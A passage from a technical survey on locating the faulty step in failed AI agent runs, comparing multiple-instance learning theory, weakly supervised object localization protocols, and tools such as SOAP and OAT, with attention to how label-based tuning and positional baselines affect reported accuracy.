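Attention pooling and mi-Net swap rankings between the two tests. In *A Two-Level Learning Method for Generalized Multi-instance Problems*, Weidmann, Frank and Pfahringer studied bags whose label depends on an interaction between items. Agent failures can also depend on an interaction, for instance when a run fails only if one agent makes an error and a checker misses it. An outcome label doesn't show whether a failure was of this kind, so an engineer can't tell from the labels which of the two tests a scorer should pass.

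A version for transcripts would be easy to build. Before training, add an extra closing message, such as "Glad I could help with this", to every successful run and to no failed run. In the test set, add it only to failed runs. A scorer that has learned to recognize faults should do about as well as it did in training, while one that has learned "no closing message, so it failed" will rank the test runs backwards. Real failures are harder to predict than Raff and Holt's artificial bags, so it would help to train a second scorer on the same runs without the message and see what AUC was possible. (Researchers who study heatmaps of images also plant features, but they do it to test the heatmap.)

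The position of the bait matters more in transcripts than in the artificial bags. If the bait message comes at the very end, no earlier step can depend on it, so a scorer that takes the maximum over steps should ignore its absence, as mi-Net does. If the message comes after step 1, the hidden states of all later steps can encode whether it was there. A single step can then show that no such message has appeared so far, and taking the maximum no longer rules out the forbidden rule. A scorer that is safe by design on independent items therefore still needs this test on transcripts, with the bait placed early.

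### Outcome accuracy and step accuracy

How far apart can the two kinds of accuracy be? Vanwinckelen (2017), in *Towards Declarative Statistical Inference*, worked this out for items that are independent of one another. Translated to agent runs, let $TP$ be the share of faulty steps that a scorer flags and $TN$ the share of innocent steps that it leaves alone. The scorer predicts failure if it flags any step. It is then right about a successful run of $n$ steps with probability

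$$TN^{\,n}$$

and about a failed run with $n$ innocent and $p$ faulty steps with probability

$$1 - TN^{\,n}(1 - TP)^{p}$$

The second expression covers every case in which the scorer flags at least one step, so the scorer gets credit for a failed run even if it flagged only steps that were not at fault. Vanwinckelen compares two scorers on data in which one item in seven is positive. Scorer A flags most items ($TN = 0.2$, $TP = 0.9$), while scorer B flags far fewer ($TN = 0.7$, $TP = 0.2$).

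| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Step accuracy | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Outcome accuracy, successful runs of 5 steps, failed runs of 2 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Outcome accuracy, successful runs of 1 step, failed runs of 6 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The last two rows use the same two scorers on runs of different lengths, and that difference alone changes which scorer predicts outcomes better.

In a more worrying case, the same formulas give high outcome accuracy for a scorer that never flags the faulty step. If it flags 5% of innocent steps, and failed runs have 50 steps while successful runs have five, it would correctly classify 92% of failed runs and 77% of successful runs. With equal numbers of each, its outcome accuracy would be 85%.

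Vanwinckelen also ran 14 learning methods on image, text and other data that came with item labels, and asked whether the methods that predicted bags best were also best on items. With AUC as the measure, the answer for the images was often the reverse. On the pictures of an object listed as "ajaxorange", the best method for whole images had an AUC of 0.966 for images and only 0.568 for the segments within them. The method with the best AUC for segments, 0.833, had just 0.314 for images. Across all 14 methods, the rank correlation between the two AUCs was −0.41. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.)

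For the same pictures, the correlation was 0.84 when measured by plain accuracy. But most segments don't show the object, so a method can get high accuracy by calling nearly everything negative. For the text data, the AUC correlations were higher than for the pictures, at 0.46 to 0.82 in the three examples that Vanwinckelen plots. Outcome accuracy sometimes tracks item accuracy, but it is an unreliable way to choose between scorers when the aim is to find faulty items.

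Vanwinckelen observed that methods built on the standard assumption were often good at picking the most positive item in a bag but bad at finding all the others. Picking the most positive item may be enough for an engineer who wants one step to look at first. AUC also penalizes a method for the positive items it misses, which suits someone looking for every contributing step.

Choe and colleagues saw a similar gap with neural networks. When they chose settings that gave the best localization, the resulting networks' classification accuracy on a set of bird photographs ranged from 26.8% to 74.5%. In many cases localization had peaked early in training, before the network had learned to tell the species apart. If outcome scorers behave the same way, training that stops when outcome prediction is best may run past the point where step blame is most accurate.

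### When outcome labels are enough

However, Doran and Ray proved that one can learn to label items accurately from bag labels under two conditions. Positive items must never appear in negative bags, and at least a fixed fraction $\gamma > 0$ of each negative item's appearances must be in negative bags. The cutlery example breaks the second condition because the fork never appears in a negative picture.

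These conditions explain why the duck problem can disappear. A positive item always comes with a positive label, so its posterior is 1, while a negative item's posterior is at most $1-\gamma$. Ranking items by posterior therefore puts every positive item above every negative one, and even a classifier trained on bag labels copied onto items can learn that ranking given enough data. Doran and Ray confirmed this on artificial data. With $\gamma = 0.1$, copied labels gave a ranking with an AUC of at least 0.95, while the same classifier's accuracy stayed at about 50%. Negative items had posteriors of up to 0.9, so the classifier labeled them positive but still ranked them below the positive items.

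A tool that blames the top-scored step needs only the ranking, so this result would be enough if its conditions held exactly for agents. They don't, because wrong arguments in recovered runs break the first condition and closing answers break the second. A weaker version still holds. A wrong argument with a posterior of 0.80 will rank first if every innocent kind of step belongs to a successful run more than 20% of the time. The retries in the example did so only 10% of the time, so they would rank above the wrong argument.

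Peng and Zhang (2019), in *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning*, go further and estimate a model's average error on items without seeing any item labels. Let $L(f(x),1)$ be the penalty for the model's score $f(x)$ if item $x$ is positive, and $L(f(x),0)$ the penalty if it is negative. Let $\pi_0$ be the share of all items that are negative. They show that the true average penalty is

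$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,L(f(x),1) + \pi_0\,\mathbb{E}_{x \mid \text{negative bag}}\big[L(f(x),0) - L(f(x),1)\big]$$

The first term treats every item as positive, which is wrong for the negative ones. The second term corrects this by swapping the penalty on the negative items. Nobody knows which items in the positive bags are negative, so the sample of negative items comes from the negative bags, where every item is negative.

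Peng and Zhang trained models on four image and text collections, using this estimate plus a penalty for breaking the bag rule. The models came close to the accuracy of models trained on item labels, with error rates of 1.7% against 1.2% on handwritten digits and 8.0% against 7.9% on newsgroup posts. The method needs a value for $\pi_0$, but the models still performed well when that value was slightly wrong.

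Peng and Zhang built the bags by drawing items at random, so their data met the assumptions by design. The main assumption is that negative items look the same in positive and negative bags. For agents, this means that the steps not at fault in a failed run must resemble the steps of successful runs. Downstream contamination violates this assumption.

The earlier example shows how much harm this does. Suppose that there are 50 failed and 50 successful runs of ten steps each, that no run has more than one retry or one wrong argument, and that the engineer sets $\pi_0$ to 0.95. Under the formula's assumptions, the share of steps of type $x$ that are faulty is

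$$1 - \pi_0\,\frac{p(x \mid \text{successful run})}{p(x)}$$

This gives 81% for retries, although none of them is the original mistake, and 62% for wrong arguments. The estimate is unbiased when its assumptions hold, but here it ranks the two in the same wrong order as the simple posteriors.

### Ordered steps

Jia and colleagues have the result closest to this problem, because their theory doesn't require items to be independent. As described earlier, their items are prefixes of a solution, and they combine the prefix scores with a weighted average. Let $p_t$ be the predicted probability that the first $t$ steps contain an error. The prediction for the whole run is

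$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

The temperature $\alpha$ controls how far the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Jia and colleagues prove that, if $\alpha$ is small enough, the scorer that gives every prefix its true label is the only one with the lowest expected loss. Their proof also assumes that, for error-free prefixes, the ratio of appearances in failed runs to appearances in successful runs stays below some fixed number. This assumption closely resembles Doran and Ray's second condition.

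The Lyon run illustrates what each part does. The run failed, so training pushes $\hat{p}$ towards 1. The table gives $\hat{p}$ for three ways of scoring the run's ten prefixes, where a score of 1 means "contains an error" and 0 means "contains no error".

| Prefixes scored 1 | $\hat{p}$ at $\alpha = 1$ | $\hat{p}$ at $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last | 0.23 | 0.9996 |
| From step 3 on (correct) | 0.92 | 0.99999 |
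| All ten | 1 | 1 |

At $\alpha = 1$, marking only the last prefix carries a large penalty, which pushes the scorer to mark earlier prefixes. At $\alpha = 0.1$ this pressure almost disappears, because marking only the last prefix is already nearly perfect. The proof requires a small $\alpha$, but as $\alpha$ shrinks, the average approaches the maximum, and in Jia and colleagues' experiments using the maximum had led the scorer to mark only the last prefix. They acknowledge a trade-off between what the theory requires and what works in practice.

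At either temperature, the failed run alone favours blaming every step from step 1 onward. Only successful runs that begin the same way counteract this, because they penalize a high score on the harmless opening. The assumption about error-free prefixes matters for this reason, but it fails for tasks that the agent never completes. In those tasks, a flawless first step appears only in failed runs, so the outcome labels can't distinguish it from a mistake.

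Outcome labels can also hide a faulty step when the agent later recovers from it. The main analysis by Jia and colleagues leaves out self-correction, so a prefix that contains an error stays wrong however the solution continues. If the Lyon agent had switched accounts at step 6 and found the 41 orders, all ten prefixes would have been labeled correct, including the one that ended with the wrong query.

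An engineer can obtain the missing successes by running each task many times, as long as the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Ordinary opening steps would then appear under both labels. The image collection on which Doran and Ray tested their theory has the same property, because it shows different objects against the same set of backgrounds, so every background appears with and without the object of interest. The engineer would have to leave tasks with no successes out of the training set, even though their failures may be the ones the engineer most wants to explain.

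## How many step labels slip in through tuning?

Choe and colleagues proved that image labels alone can't always determine where an object is. They also found that earlier researchers had got around this problem by using location labels for tuning. The researchers trained their methods without boxes or outlines, as their papers claimed. But every method has settings that training doesn't determine, such as the learning rate or how much of each picture to hide, and the researchers chose these by checking which values put the boxes in the right places. One group picked a cut-off by "observing a few qualitative results", another ran a grid search, and several compared settings on the test images themselves.

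Step labels affect the result even if they only help someone choose between finished models. Suppose an engineer builds 30 versions of a step-scoring tool, checks each against 20 transcripts that a colleague marked by hand, and keeps the version that agrees best. The engineer can truthfully say the tool never trained on a step label, but a team with no marked transcripts would have to pick one of the 30 blindly and couldn't expect the same accuracy.

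### How a fixed threshold produced false gains

One of these settings is the threshold that turns a score map into a box. A program rescales the map so that its highest score is 1, marks every pixel at or above the threshold, and draws the tightest box around the largest marked area. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) report in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, the journal version of their study, that class activation mapping used a threshold of 0.2 and a later method, CutMix, used 0.15. They could not establish which value the released code for two other methods had used.

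A shared threshold looks fair, but it favours maps with evenly spread scores. Here are two made-up maps of the same duck:

| Patch | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Body | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Tail | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Water | 0.05 | 0.10 |

At a threshold of 0.2, map A gives a box around the duck's head and map B gives a box around the whole duck. The patches rank in the same order in both maps, and lowering map A's threshold to 0.11 would give it the same box as map B. Several methods that followed class activation mapping hid random parts of the picture during training or erased the highest-scoring parts. This can spread the scores out, so these methods could gain accuracy at a fixed threshold without locating anything better.

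In one real duck picture, the best threshold was 0.15 for class activation mapping, 0.25 for a method called hide-and-seek and 0.35 for one called adversarial complementary learning. Even at its own best threshold, adversarial complementary learning drew a worse box than class activation mapping did. The overlap with the true box was 0.66, against 0.73. (Overlap here is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together.)

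Choe and colleagues therefore scored each method at whichever threshold suited it best:

$$\text{MaxBoxAcc} = \max_{\tau}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{overlap}(\text{box}_n(\tau), B_n) \ge 0.5\big]$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold, $B_n$ is the true box in image $n$, and the bracket counts 1 when the two boxes overlap by at least half.

Many older papers had a second source of false gains because they counted a box as correct only if the network also predicted the right class. A better classifier therefore looked like a better localizer. In the journal version, hide-and-seek raised average classification accuracy by 2.8 points over class activation mapping but lowered the localization score by 1.4 points.

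### The same labels for everyone

To compare the methods fairly, Choe and colleagues gave each the same amount of location supervision. They divided every dataset into three parts that share no images. The first has only image labels and is for training. The second is a small set with boxes or outlines, for tuning settings. The third is for the final score, and researchers may not check it repeatedly while adjusting a method. The tuning sets held ten images per class for ImageNet (10,000 in all), about five for a collection of bird photographs (1,000) and 25 for OpenImages (2,500).

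They tested class activation mapping and five later methods with three network designs ("backbones") on each dataset. For every combination, they drew 30 random settings, trained a model with each, and kept the one that did best on the tuning set. They drew from the whole range in which a setting could work, because a narrower range would have relied on someone's earlier experience with labels. The search took about 9,000 GPU hours.

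They also trained a model directly on the tuning labels to see how well it would perform. This baseline was a standard network that predicts whether each pixel belongs to an object. The scores below are averages over the three backbones, using box accuracy for ImageNet and the bird dataset and a pixel-level measure for OpenImages.

| | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
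| Class activation mapping (2016) | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Best later method | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 | 64.0 |
| Trained directly on the tuning labels | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |

Three years of published improvements added 0.2 points overall, and no later method was best on all three datasets. Training a model directly on the labels, which researchers had treated as a minor aid to tuning, added almost 12 points.

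The direct model's lead on the birds is partly a quirk of that dataset. Every picture shows a bird, so the model had a thousand examples of one kind of object and didn't have to tell species apart. Its scores were also somewhat too high, because it trained on all the tuning labels and kept none back for choosing its settings. The journal version corrected this by first choosing those settings on a fifth of the labels. It also scored every weakly supervised method at the end of training instead of at its best point, and changed some of the measures. Class activation mapping then averaged 64.5, which no later method beat, and the direct model averaged 72.3. The direct model overtook class activation mapping with one labelled image per class on the birds and OpenImages, and with three per class on ImageNet.

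The 30 random settings also show how well the method does when there are no labels to tune it with. In the first version of the study, 66% of the random settings on the bird photographs did worse than a fixed blob in the middle of every image. A researcher without labels has to guess the settings, so their result is a draw from that distribution, while the published figure comes from its top end.

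### What later researchers kept

Later papers have adopted parts of the protocol. *TeD-Loc* (2025) follows it closely and keeps the extra thousand bird photographs as a separate tuning set. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) uses the same evaluation code with an improved box measure, and *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) applies that code to heatmaps from interpretability methods. *Pro2SAM* (2025) also reports the improved measure, but its description of the data mentions only training and final evaluation images, with no separate tuning set.

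Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found public code from after 2020 that still used the test set for tuning. They also object to the existing protocol because a team with no bounding boxes can't use a thousand of them to choose settings, and it can't find the best threshold on the test set, which the formula above requires.

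Murtaza and colleagues measured how much the labels help. With one common backbone, class activation mapping scored 70.4% on the birds when human-drawn boxes guided the choice of model. When they chose the model by its classification accuracy instead, the score fell to 29.4%, even though they still used the test boxes to pick the best threshold. On ImageNet it fell from 64.1% to 46.8%. This fits with Choe and colleagues' observation that localization peaked early in training. An engineer who picks a step-scoring tool by how well it predicts outcomes similarly risks choosing one that is poor at locating the step that caused the failure.

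Murtaza and colleagues propose getting rough boxes from other software. They used boxes from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, to choose both the model and the threshold, and still reached 68.0% on the birds and 63.9% on ImageNet. Deliberately distorting human-drawn boxes hardly hurt the choice of model, so labels for tuning apparently don't have to be precise. Boxes from an older program called selective search were good enough for choosing a model on the birds (61.2%), but accuracy dropped to 22.8% when they also used those boxes to set the threshold.

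For transcripts, the obvious way to get rough labels is to have a language model read the log and name a step. Tuning on these labels might work if the model's mistakes were scattered around the right step, like the distorted boxes. But if the model tends to name the last retry, as in the Lyon run, tuning would favour settings that blame retries.

### SOAP and its labelled runs

The same question arises for agents with SOAP, a method from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues that learns from failed runs. Neither of its two scoring stages trains on step labels.

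In the first stage, a language model reads the runs, and SOAP averages its hidden states over the tokens of each step to get one vector $v$ per step. It stacks the vectors from a set of reference runs into a matrix $R$ and applies a singular value decomposition:

$$R = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in the space of hidden states, and they come in order of importance. The first few may mostly capture things that nearly all steps share, such as format and style. SOAP selects a band $\mathcal{C}$ of neighbouring directions and measures how strongly a step's vector points along them:

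$$q(v) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \langle v, V_c\rangle^2, \qquad S(s) = \frac{1}{q(v) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so the reference directions mainly describe ordinary steps. A step that has little in common with them gets a small $q$ and a high blame score $S$.

The second stage moves blame from later steps back to the earlier ones that they depend on. Of all the attention that step $t$ pays to earlier steps, let $a_{t,i}$ be the share that goes to step $i$, and let $S_t$ be the first-stage score of step $t$. In a run of $T$ steps, SOAP uses these shares to average the scores of the steps after $i$:

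$$B_i = \frac{a_{i+1,i}\,S_{i+1} + \dots + a_{T,i}\,S_T}{a_{i+1,i} + \dots + a_{T,i}}$$

It then adds $\gamma B_i$ to the score of step $i$. Another setting, the window, limits how many earlier steps each step can pass blame to.

Suppose the wrong query at step 3 of the Lyon run starts with a score of 4, and the seven later steps average 6, with step 8 highest at 7. If all seven attend mostly to step 3 and the window is one step, $B_3 = 6$ and the later steps' scores don't change. With $\gamma = 0.6$, step 3's final score is $4 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.6$, which is higher than step 8's.

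Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used step labels to choose the layer that supplies the hidden states, the band of directions, the group of attention layers, $\gamma$ and the window. They split the runs into 30% for unlabelled reference, 20% with labels for choosing settings, and 50% for the final test. In the short, algorithm-generated part of Who&When, the 20% for choosing settings is about 25 runs. They first picked the layer and the band by accuracy on those runs, from 210 possible bands per layer, and then picked the other three settings from 168 combinations. With 25 runs, accuracy can only change in steps of four percentage points, so many settings must have tied or come close. The image researchers, by comparison, had at least a thousand labelled examples for choosing among 30 settings.

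The paper discloses all of this, and the test labels weren't used to make the choice. The result is therefore a fair estimate of what SOAP achieves with about 25 labelled runs for tuning, but it doesn't show what SOAP would achieve with only outcome labels.

These are the main comparisons, using hidden states from Qwen3.5-9B. Each figure is the percentage of runs in which the top-scored step was the labelled one.

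| Method | Use of the tuning labels | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of step | None | 12.10 | 5.08 |
| SOAP with a random basis | Choosing settings | 33.33 | 25.29 |
| Probe | Training and choosing settings | 43.92 | 20.69 |
| SOAP | Choosing settings | 47.62 | 34.48 |

The random basis replaces the learned directions with random ones, which hold no information about agents or failures. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues then used the step labels to tune the settings again. On the short runs, this version still found the labelled step almost three times as often as random choice. SOAP's lead over random choice is about 35 points, and learning from failed runs accounts for only 14. The other 21 come from some mixture of the hidden states, the attention weights and the tuning on labels, which this comparison can't separate.

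Another experiment suggests that the tuning matters a great deal. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues switched off the attention stage and kept the chosen layer and band width. The chosen band then found the labelled step in 39.15% of short runs. A band of the same width starting at the first direction, a natural default, found it in 12.70%, and random directions found it in 13.23%. Both are close to random choice. On the long runs, the band chosen using the labels happened to start at the first direction, so the default would have done equally well. A team without labels could not tell whether the default would match the tuned band on its own runs.

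The other settings don't have safe defaults either. With Qwen3.5-9B on the short runs, the best $\gamma$ was 0.6 and the earliest attention layers worked best. With a DeepSeek model of similar size, the best $\gamma$ on the same runs was 1.0 and late layers worked better. On the long runs, the DeepSeek model's best $\gamma$ was 0, which turns off the attention stage.

The probe, a logistic regression on hidden states, is the counterpart of the direct model in the image study. It learns from the same labelled runs that SOAP used for tuning. Direct training won easily in the image study, but here it did worse than SOAP on both parts of Who&When and on both parts of TraceElephant that the researchers tested, with either language model. So with a couple of dozen labelled runs or fewer, using them to choose SOAP's settings seems better than using them to train this particular probe.

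The amount of data is a likely reason for the reversal. A network gets thousands of labelled pixels from one labelled bird photograph, but a probe gets only one faulty step from a labelled run. The probe had to fit 4,096 weights from about 25 faulty steps, and from about 12 on the long runs, where it did much worse. It also lacked the attention stage that SOAP uses to move blame backwards. On the short runs with Qwen3.5-9B, the probe beat SOAP's first stage alone, by 43.92% to 39.15%, and SOAP scored higher only after moving blame backwards. The same correction might have helped the probe. The result also doesn't show which approach would do better with 200 labelled runs.

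All these figures come from test sets of only 63 short runs and 29 long ones, so one run is worth 1.6 points in the first set and 3.4 in the second. SOAP's lead over the probe on the short runs is about two runs, which is less than the sampling error of about six points on a single test set of 63. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues averaged over three random divisions of the data, which helps, but all three draw on the same 126 runs. They warn against reading anything into differences smaller than two to five points on one of these sets. SOAP's lead over the random basis is well above that range on the short runs, but with the DeepSeek model on the long runs, the two differ by only about one point.

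Tuning also complicates the comparison between SOAP and its competitors. The other methods ran with the settings their own papers recommend, while SOAP's settings came from labelled runs of the same benchmark used for the comparison. Choe and colleagues had found that similarly unequal tuning explained some of the apparent progress in images. SOAP might still win after equal tuning, since its leads are large, but the published gap combines any advantage of the method itself with the advantage from tuning.

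Two further results depend on labels more than they appear to. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues report that SOAP needs only about a dozen unlabelled reference runs to reach 43.39% on the short runs, but the tuning set for that test still had about 25 labelled runs. They also took reference runs from one benchmark and tested SOAP on another, and accuracy often held up fairly well. But they chose the settings for each test with labels from the target benchmark, this time using half of its runs instead of a fifth. The experiment therefore shows that the directions transfer between benchmarks, but not whether the settings do.

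### OAT and the number of guesses

OAT, from Yeh and colleagues, has a better claim to working without step labels. It learns only from successful runs of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which an agent uses online tools. It takes one vector per step from a language model, compresses it to 64 numbers, and draws a smooth curve $X$ through the vectors of the whole run. A small network $f$ then updates a running summary $z$ as it moves along the curve:

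$$z(u) = z(0) + \int_0^u f(v, z(v))\, dX(v)$$

Here $u$ goes from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end. OAT reconstructs each step's vector from the summary, and the squared error is the step's blame score. Because OAT is trained on successful runs, it should make larger errors when a run departs from their usual course. An additional gate weakens changes of an unfamiliar size or direction, so that a new kind of task doesn't disturb the summary too much.

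Yeh and colleagues use two rules to turn the scores into a set of suspect steps. One flags the three highest-scored steps. The other flags steps that score above a threshold, set so that 80% of the steps in successful runs that OAT didn't train on fall below it. Setting this threshold requires no step labels, whereas the image researchers needed labels to set theirs.

The researchers tested OAT on 88 failed runs in which they had marked every contributing step themselves. The runs average about seven steps, of which 1.6 are marked. In the table, the hit rate is the share of runs in which a method flagged at least one marked step. AUROC (also called AUC) here compares the scores of marked and unmarked steps in the same run, so it doesn't depend on a threshold.

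| Method | F1 | Hit rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random step | 0.255 | 0.284 | 0.529 |
| GPT-5 as a judge | 0.181 | 0.250 | 0.515 |
| One-class SVM | 0.411 | 0.772 | 0.569 |
| Isolation forest | 0.411 | 0.784 | 0.589 |
| OAT, top three steps | 0.420 | 0.777 | 0.629 |
| OAT, threshold | 0.435 | 0.566 | 0.629 |

OAT's first rule named three steps per run and the random baseline named one, so OAT's large lead over the first two rows may partly reflect the extra guesses. In a seven-step run with one faulty step, going from one random guess to three raises the hit rate from 14% to 43% and the expected F1 from 0.14 to 0.21. The judge could name as many steps as it liked, but its low recall suggests that it usually named only one or two.

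A method that marks more of the input catches more of the target, which is the same threshold problem as in the duck pictures. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) compares methods at equal box area, because the same threshold produced boxes of different sizes. For transcripts, the equivalent is to have every tool flag the same number of steps.

The one-class SVM and the isolation forest are better baselines. Both are standard anomaly detectors that long predate language-model agents, and their high recall shows that they also flagged several steps per run. They look at each step separately, with no curve and no running summary. OAT's F1 is 0.42 to 0.44 against their 0.41, and the isolation forest has the best hit rate in the table. Most of the gain over a single guess therefore comes from flagging several unusual steps, which any anomaly detector can do,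 and OAT's model of how runs unfold adds a little more.

AUROC doesn't depend on the number of guesses. OAT scored 0.629, a modest improvement on 0.529 for random scores and 0.589 for the isolation forest. On Who&When, OAT's lead over random scores was larger (0.758 against 0.547), but Yeh and colleagues didn't run the two older detectors there.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues later tested OAT with different numbers of guesses on the short Who&When runs, using hidden states from a smaller model. With one guess, it found the faulty step 17% of the time, not far above the 12% for random choice. With three, it found the step 56.72% of the time, compared with about 36% for three random guesses. OAT's scores contain information about the faulty step, but they are better for making a shortlist than for identifying a single step.

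Flagging several steps also affects Yeh and colleagues' check of whether OAT finds the start of a failure. The earliest step that OAT flagged fell before the labelled step in 68% of Who&When runs and after it in 32%. They took this to mean that OAT finds origins about twice as often as symptoms. But a false alarm on an earlier step would also count as an origin, and the earliest of several flags tends to come early anyway. The two shares add up to 100%, so they don't show how often the flag was exactly right. For OAT's single highest-scored step, the split was 50 to 50.

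Step labels may have had a small influence on OAT as well. Yeh and colleagues compared different layers, ways of averaging and numbers of guesses on the same 88 labelled failures they used for the main results, and they adopted the layer and averaging method that did best. The paper describes no separate labelled set for choosing these settings, so a reader can't tell whether they were chosen before or after the comparison.

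### What to report about labels

*Latent Commonality Expectation-Maximisation for Box-supervised Tree Crown Instance Segmentation* (2026), a paper on outlining tree crowns in aerial images, is a good model for disclosure. Its method trains only on boxes. The paper states that about 170 configurations were tried on 108 validation images with exact outlines, and it describes the method as trained without outlines but calibrated on a small set of them.

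A report on a step-scoring tool should likewise give the number of labelled runs, every choice that they influenced and how many alternatives were in play. Labels that someone looked at informally count too, as when an engineer reads a few marked transcripts and then changes the layer. The report should also give the accuracy of a simple model that trains directly on the same labels. If the simple model wins, as it did with images, the labels were more useful than the method. For SOAP on the short runs, the statement could read:

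Tuning used about 25 runs with step labels to choose the layer, the band of directions, the attention layers, the strength and the window from more than a thousand combinations. The tuned tool found the labelled step in 47.6% of 63 test runs. A probe trained on the same 25 runs found it in 43.9%, and random choice found it in 12.1%.

A team that plans to use a tool with only outcome labels also needs to know the tool's accuracy without tuning. The tool's developers can estimate this by drawing settings at random, as Choe and colleagues did, and publishing the whole spread of results along with the best one.

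## How well does blame by position or length alone score?

Random choice is often too easy a baseline to beat. Choe and colleagues showed this for photographs with a rule that ignores the image's content and gives every image the same round blob of scores, highest at the centre. Their measures use whichever threshold works best, so on datasets with boxes the rule amounts to drawing one centred box of the best fixed size on every photograph. The blob scored 52.3 overall, against 63.8 for class activation mapping, so training a network added only 11.5 points.

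The blob does well because photographers usually put the subject in the middle and fill much of the frame with it. On the bird photographs it scored 59.7 and beat 66% of the randomly chosen settings of the trained methods. Choe and colleagues suspect this happens because every picture in that collection shows a bird. A network that only has to distinguish species can rely on a beak or a wing, and a tight box around a beak overlaps the whole bird less than a large box in the middle does.

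Failed runs also have regularities of this kind. Some agents go wrong in their first few steps and never recover, while others work normally and then give up at the end. In the short Who&When runs, the labelled step is on average the fourth of about nine. A tool that favours the usual position will score above chance even if it ignores what happened in the run.

### Working out the chance level

A random guess in a run of $n$ steps is right with probability $1/n$ if one step is labelled. For a whole test set the chance level is the average of these probabilities:

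$$\text{chance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{a_i}{n_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $n_i$ is the length of run $i$ and $a_i$ is the number of steps that count as correct (usually 1). For a tool that gets $k$ guesses at one labelled step, $a_i$ becomes $k$, or $n_i$ if the run is shorter than that.

Dividing one by the average run length understates the chance level whenever lengths vary. Two runs of 2 and 18 steps average ten steps, which would give 10%, but the chance level is (1/2 + 1/18)/2, or 28%. The long Who&When runs average 51.6 steps, which would give 1.9%, but the chance level is 4.2%. In one set of failed airline customer-service runs, the average is 5.5 steps and the chance level is 50%, because 14 of the 34 runs have only one step. Every tool is right on those 14, so it is better to leave them out.

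### Lift over position

Naagarajan and Streif collected these figures in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, an October 2026 audit of 14 sets of runs from five benchmarks. They propose reporting a tool's accuracy as its lift over position:

$$L = \text{Acc}(f) - A_{\text{pos}}$$

Here $\text{Acc}(f)$ is the tool's step accuracy and $A_{\text{pos}}$ is the accuracy of the best of three rules, which always name the first, middle or last step. Computing it takes four steps:

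1. Score the three rules and random choice on the labelled runs.
2. Pick the best rule on a random half of the runs and score it on the other half, then repeat this over many random splits. This avoids choosing a rule on the runs that judge it.
3. Subtract, and report an interval and a significance test along with the lift.
4. If several tools or benchmarks appear together, correct the tests for their number.

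The table shows some of the results. The "activation distance" tool picks the step whose hidden state is furthest from those in successful runs. The judges are language models that read the log.

| Failed runs | Chance | Best position rule | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 31% | 96% (last) | 12%, activation distance |
| Airline customer service | 50% | 88% (last) | 53%, activation distance |
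| Who&When, short | 12% | 16% (first) | 30%, GPT-4o judge |
| Who&When, long | 4% | 12% (last) | 17%, GPT-4o judge |
| TRAIL, information retrieval | 6% | 10% (middle) | 0%, GPT-4o judge |
| School mathematics | 21% | 19% | 52%, Qwen2.5-7B judge |

The 96% in the first row comes mostly from how Naagarajan and Streif made the labels. They looked for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Where no such change existed, they labelled the step where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. In a larger collection of 596 failures from the same two domains, only 11.1% had such a database change. On 38 failures that did have one, the best position rule scored 44%, and chance was 43%.

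The convention also explains part of the tools' poor scores. When the researchers told a Mistral judge that the label for an abandoned task was the giving-up point, its accuracy on the airline runs rose from 41% to 85%. Naming the last step every time still scored higher, at 88%. A tool with a negative lift may therefore have used the content of the run but looked for a different kind of step than the one labeled. A positive lift does show that the tool used more information than the three rules do.

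On Who&When, lift separates strong methods from weak ones. Six of ten published results stayed above the best position rule after allowing for sampling error, including one of 51.6% on the short runs. But on the long runs, the best result in the benchmark's original paper was 8.6%, below the 12.1% from always naming the last step. The GPT-4o judge's lead on the long runs is three runs out of 58.

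The three rules are also not the strongest possible. Always naming the second step scores 26.0% on the short runs, slightly more than the original paper's best method there (25.4%) and well above the 17% that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues measured for OAT's top-scored step, although they tested on half of the runs at a time. SOAP scores far higher than all of these, at 47.6%. But a team with only outcome labels couldn't have chosen the second-step rule in advance, because finding that the second step is the best guess requires step labels.

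Position is a weak guide in TRAIL, a collection of agent runs in which people marked the errors. Naagarajan and Streif audited 143 of these runs. The runs are about 32 steps long, and the labelled step doesn't tend to fall near the start or the end. The best position rule found it in only 10% of the information-retrieval runs and 3% of the software runs. A GPT-4o judge never named the exact step, and a method based on error words, repetition and drift from the task scored 7.7 points below the position rule.

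The judge came within two steps of the label in 18% of the TRAIL runs, which is little better than chance, since a five-step window covers about 16% of a 32-step run. The labels may explain some of the failure, because 81% of these runs contain more than one marked error and the audit scored against only one. Still, a benchmark where errors follow no positional pattern can be just as hard for a tool, so a low position baseline is no reason to expect the tool to do well.

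On the mathematics problems, by contrast, blaming a step by its position does no better than chance, and the judges clearly do better. Naagarajan and Streif tested 30 pairings of a method with a benchmark, and the six that remained significant after correction for multiple tests were all judges on mathematics.

### When one step gives the answer away

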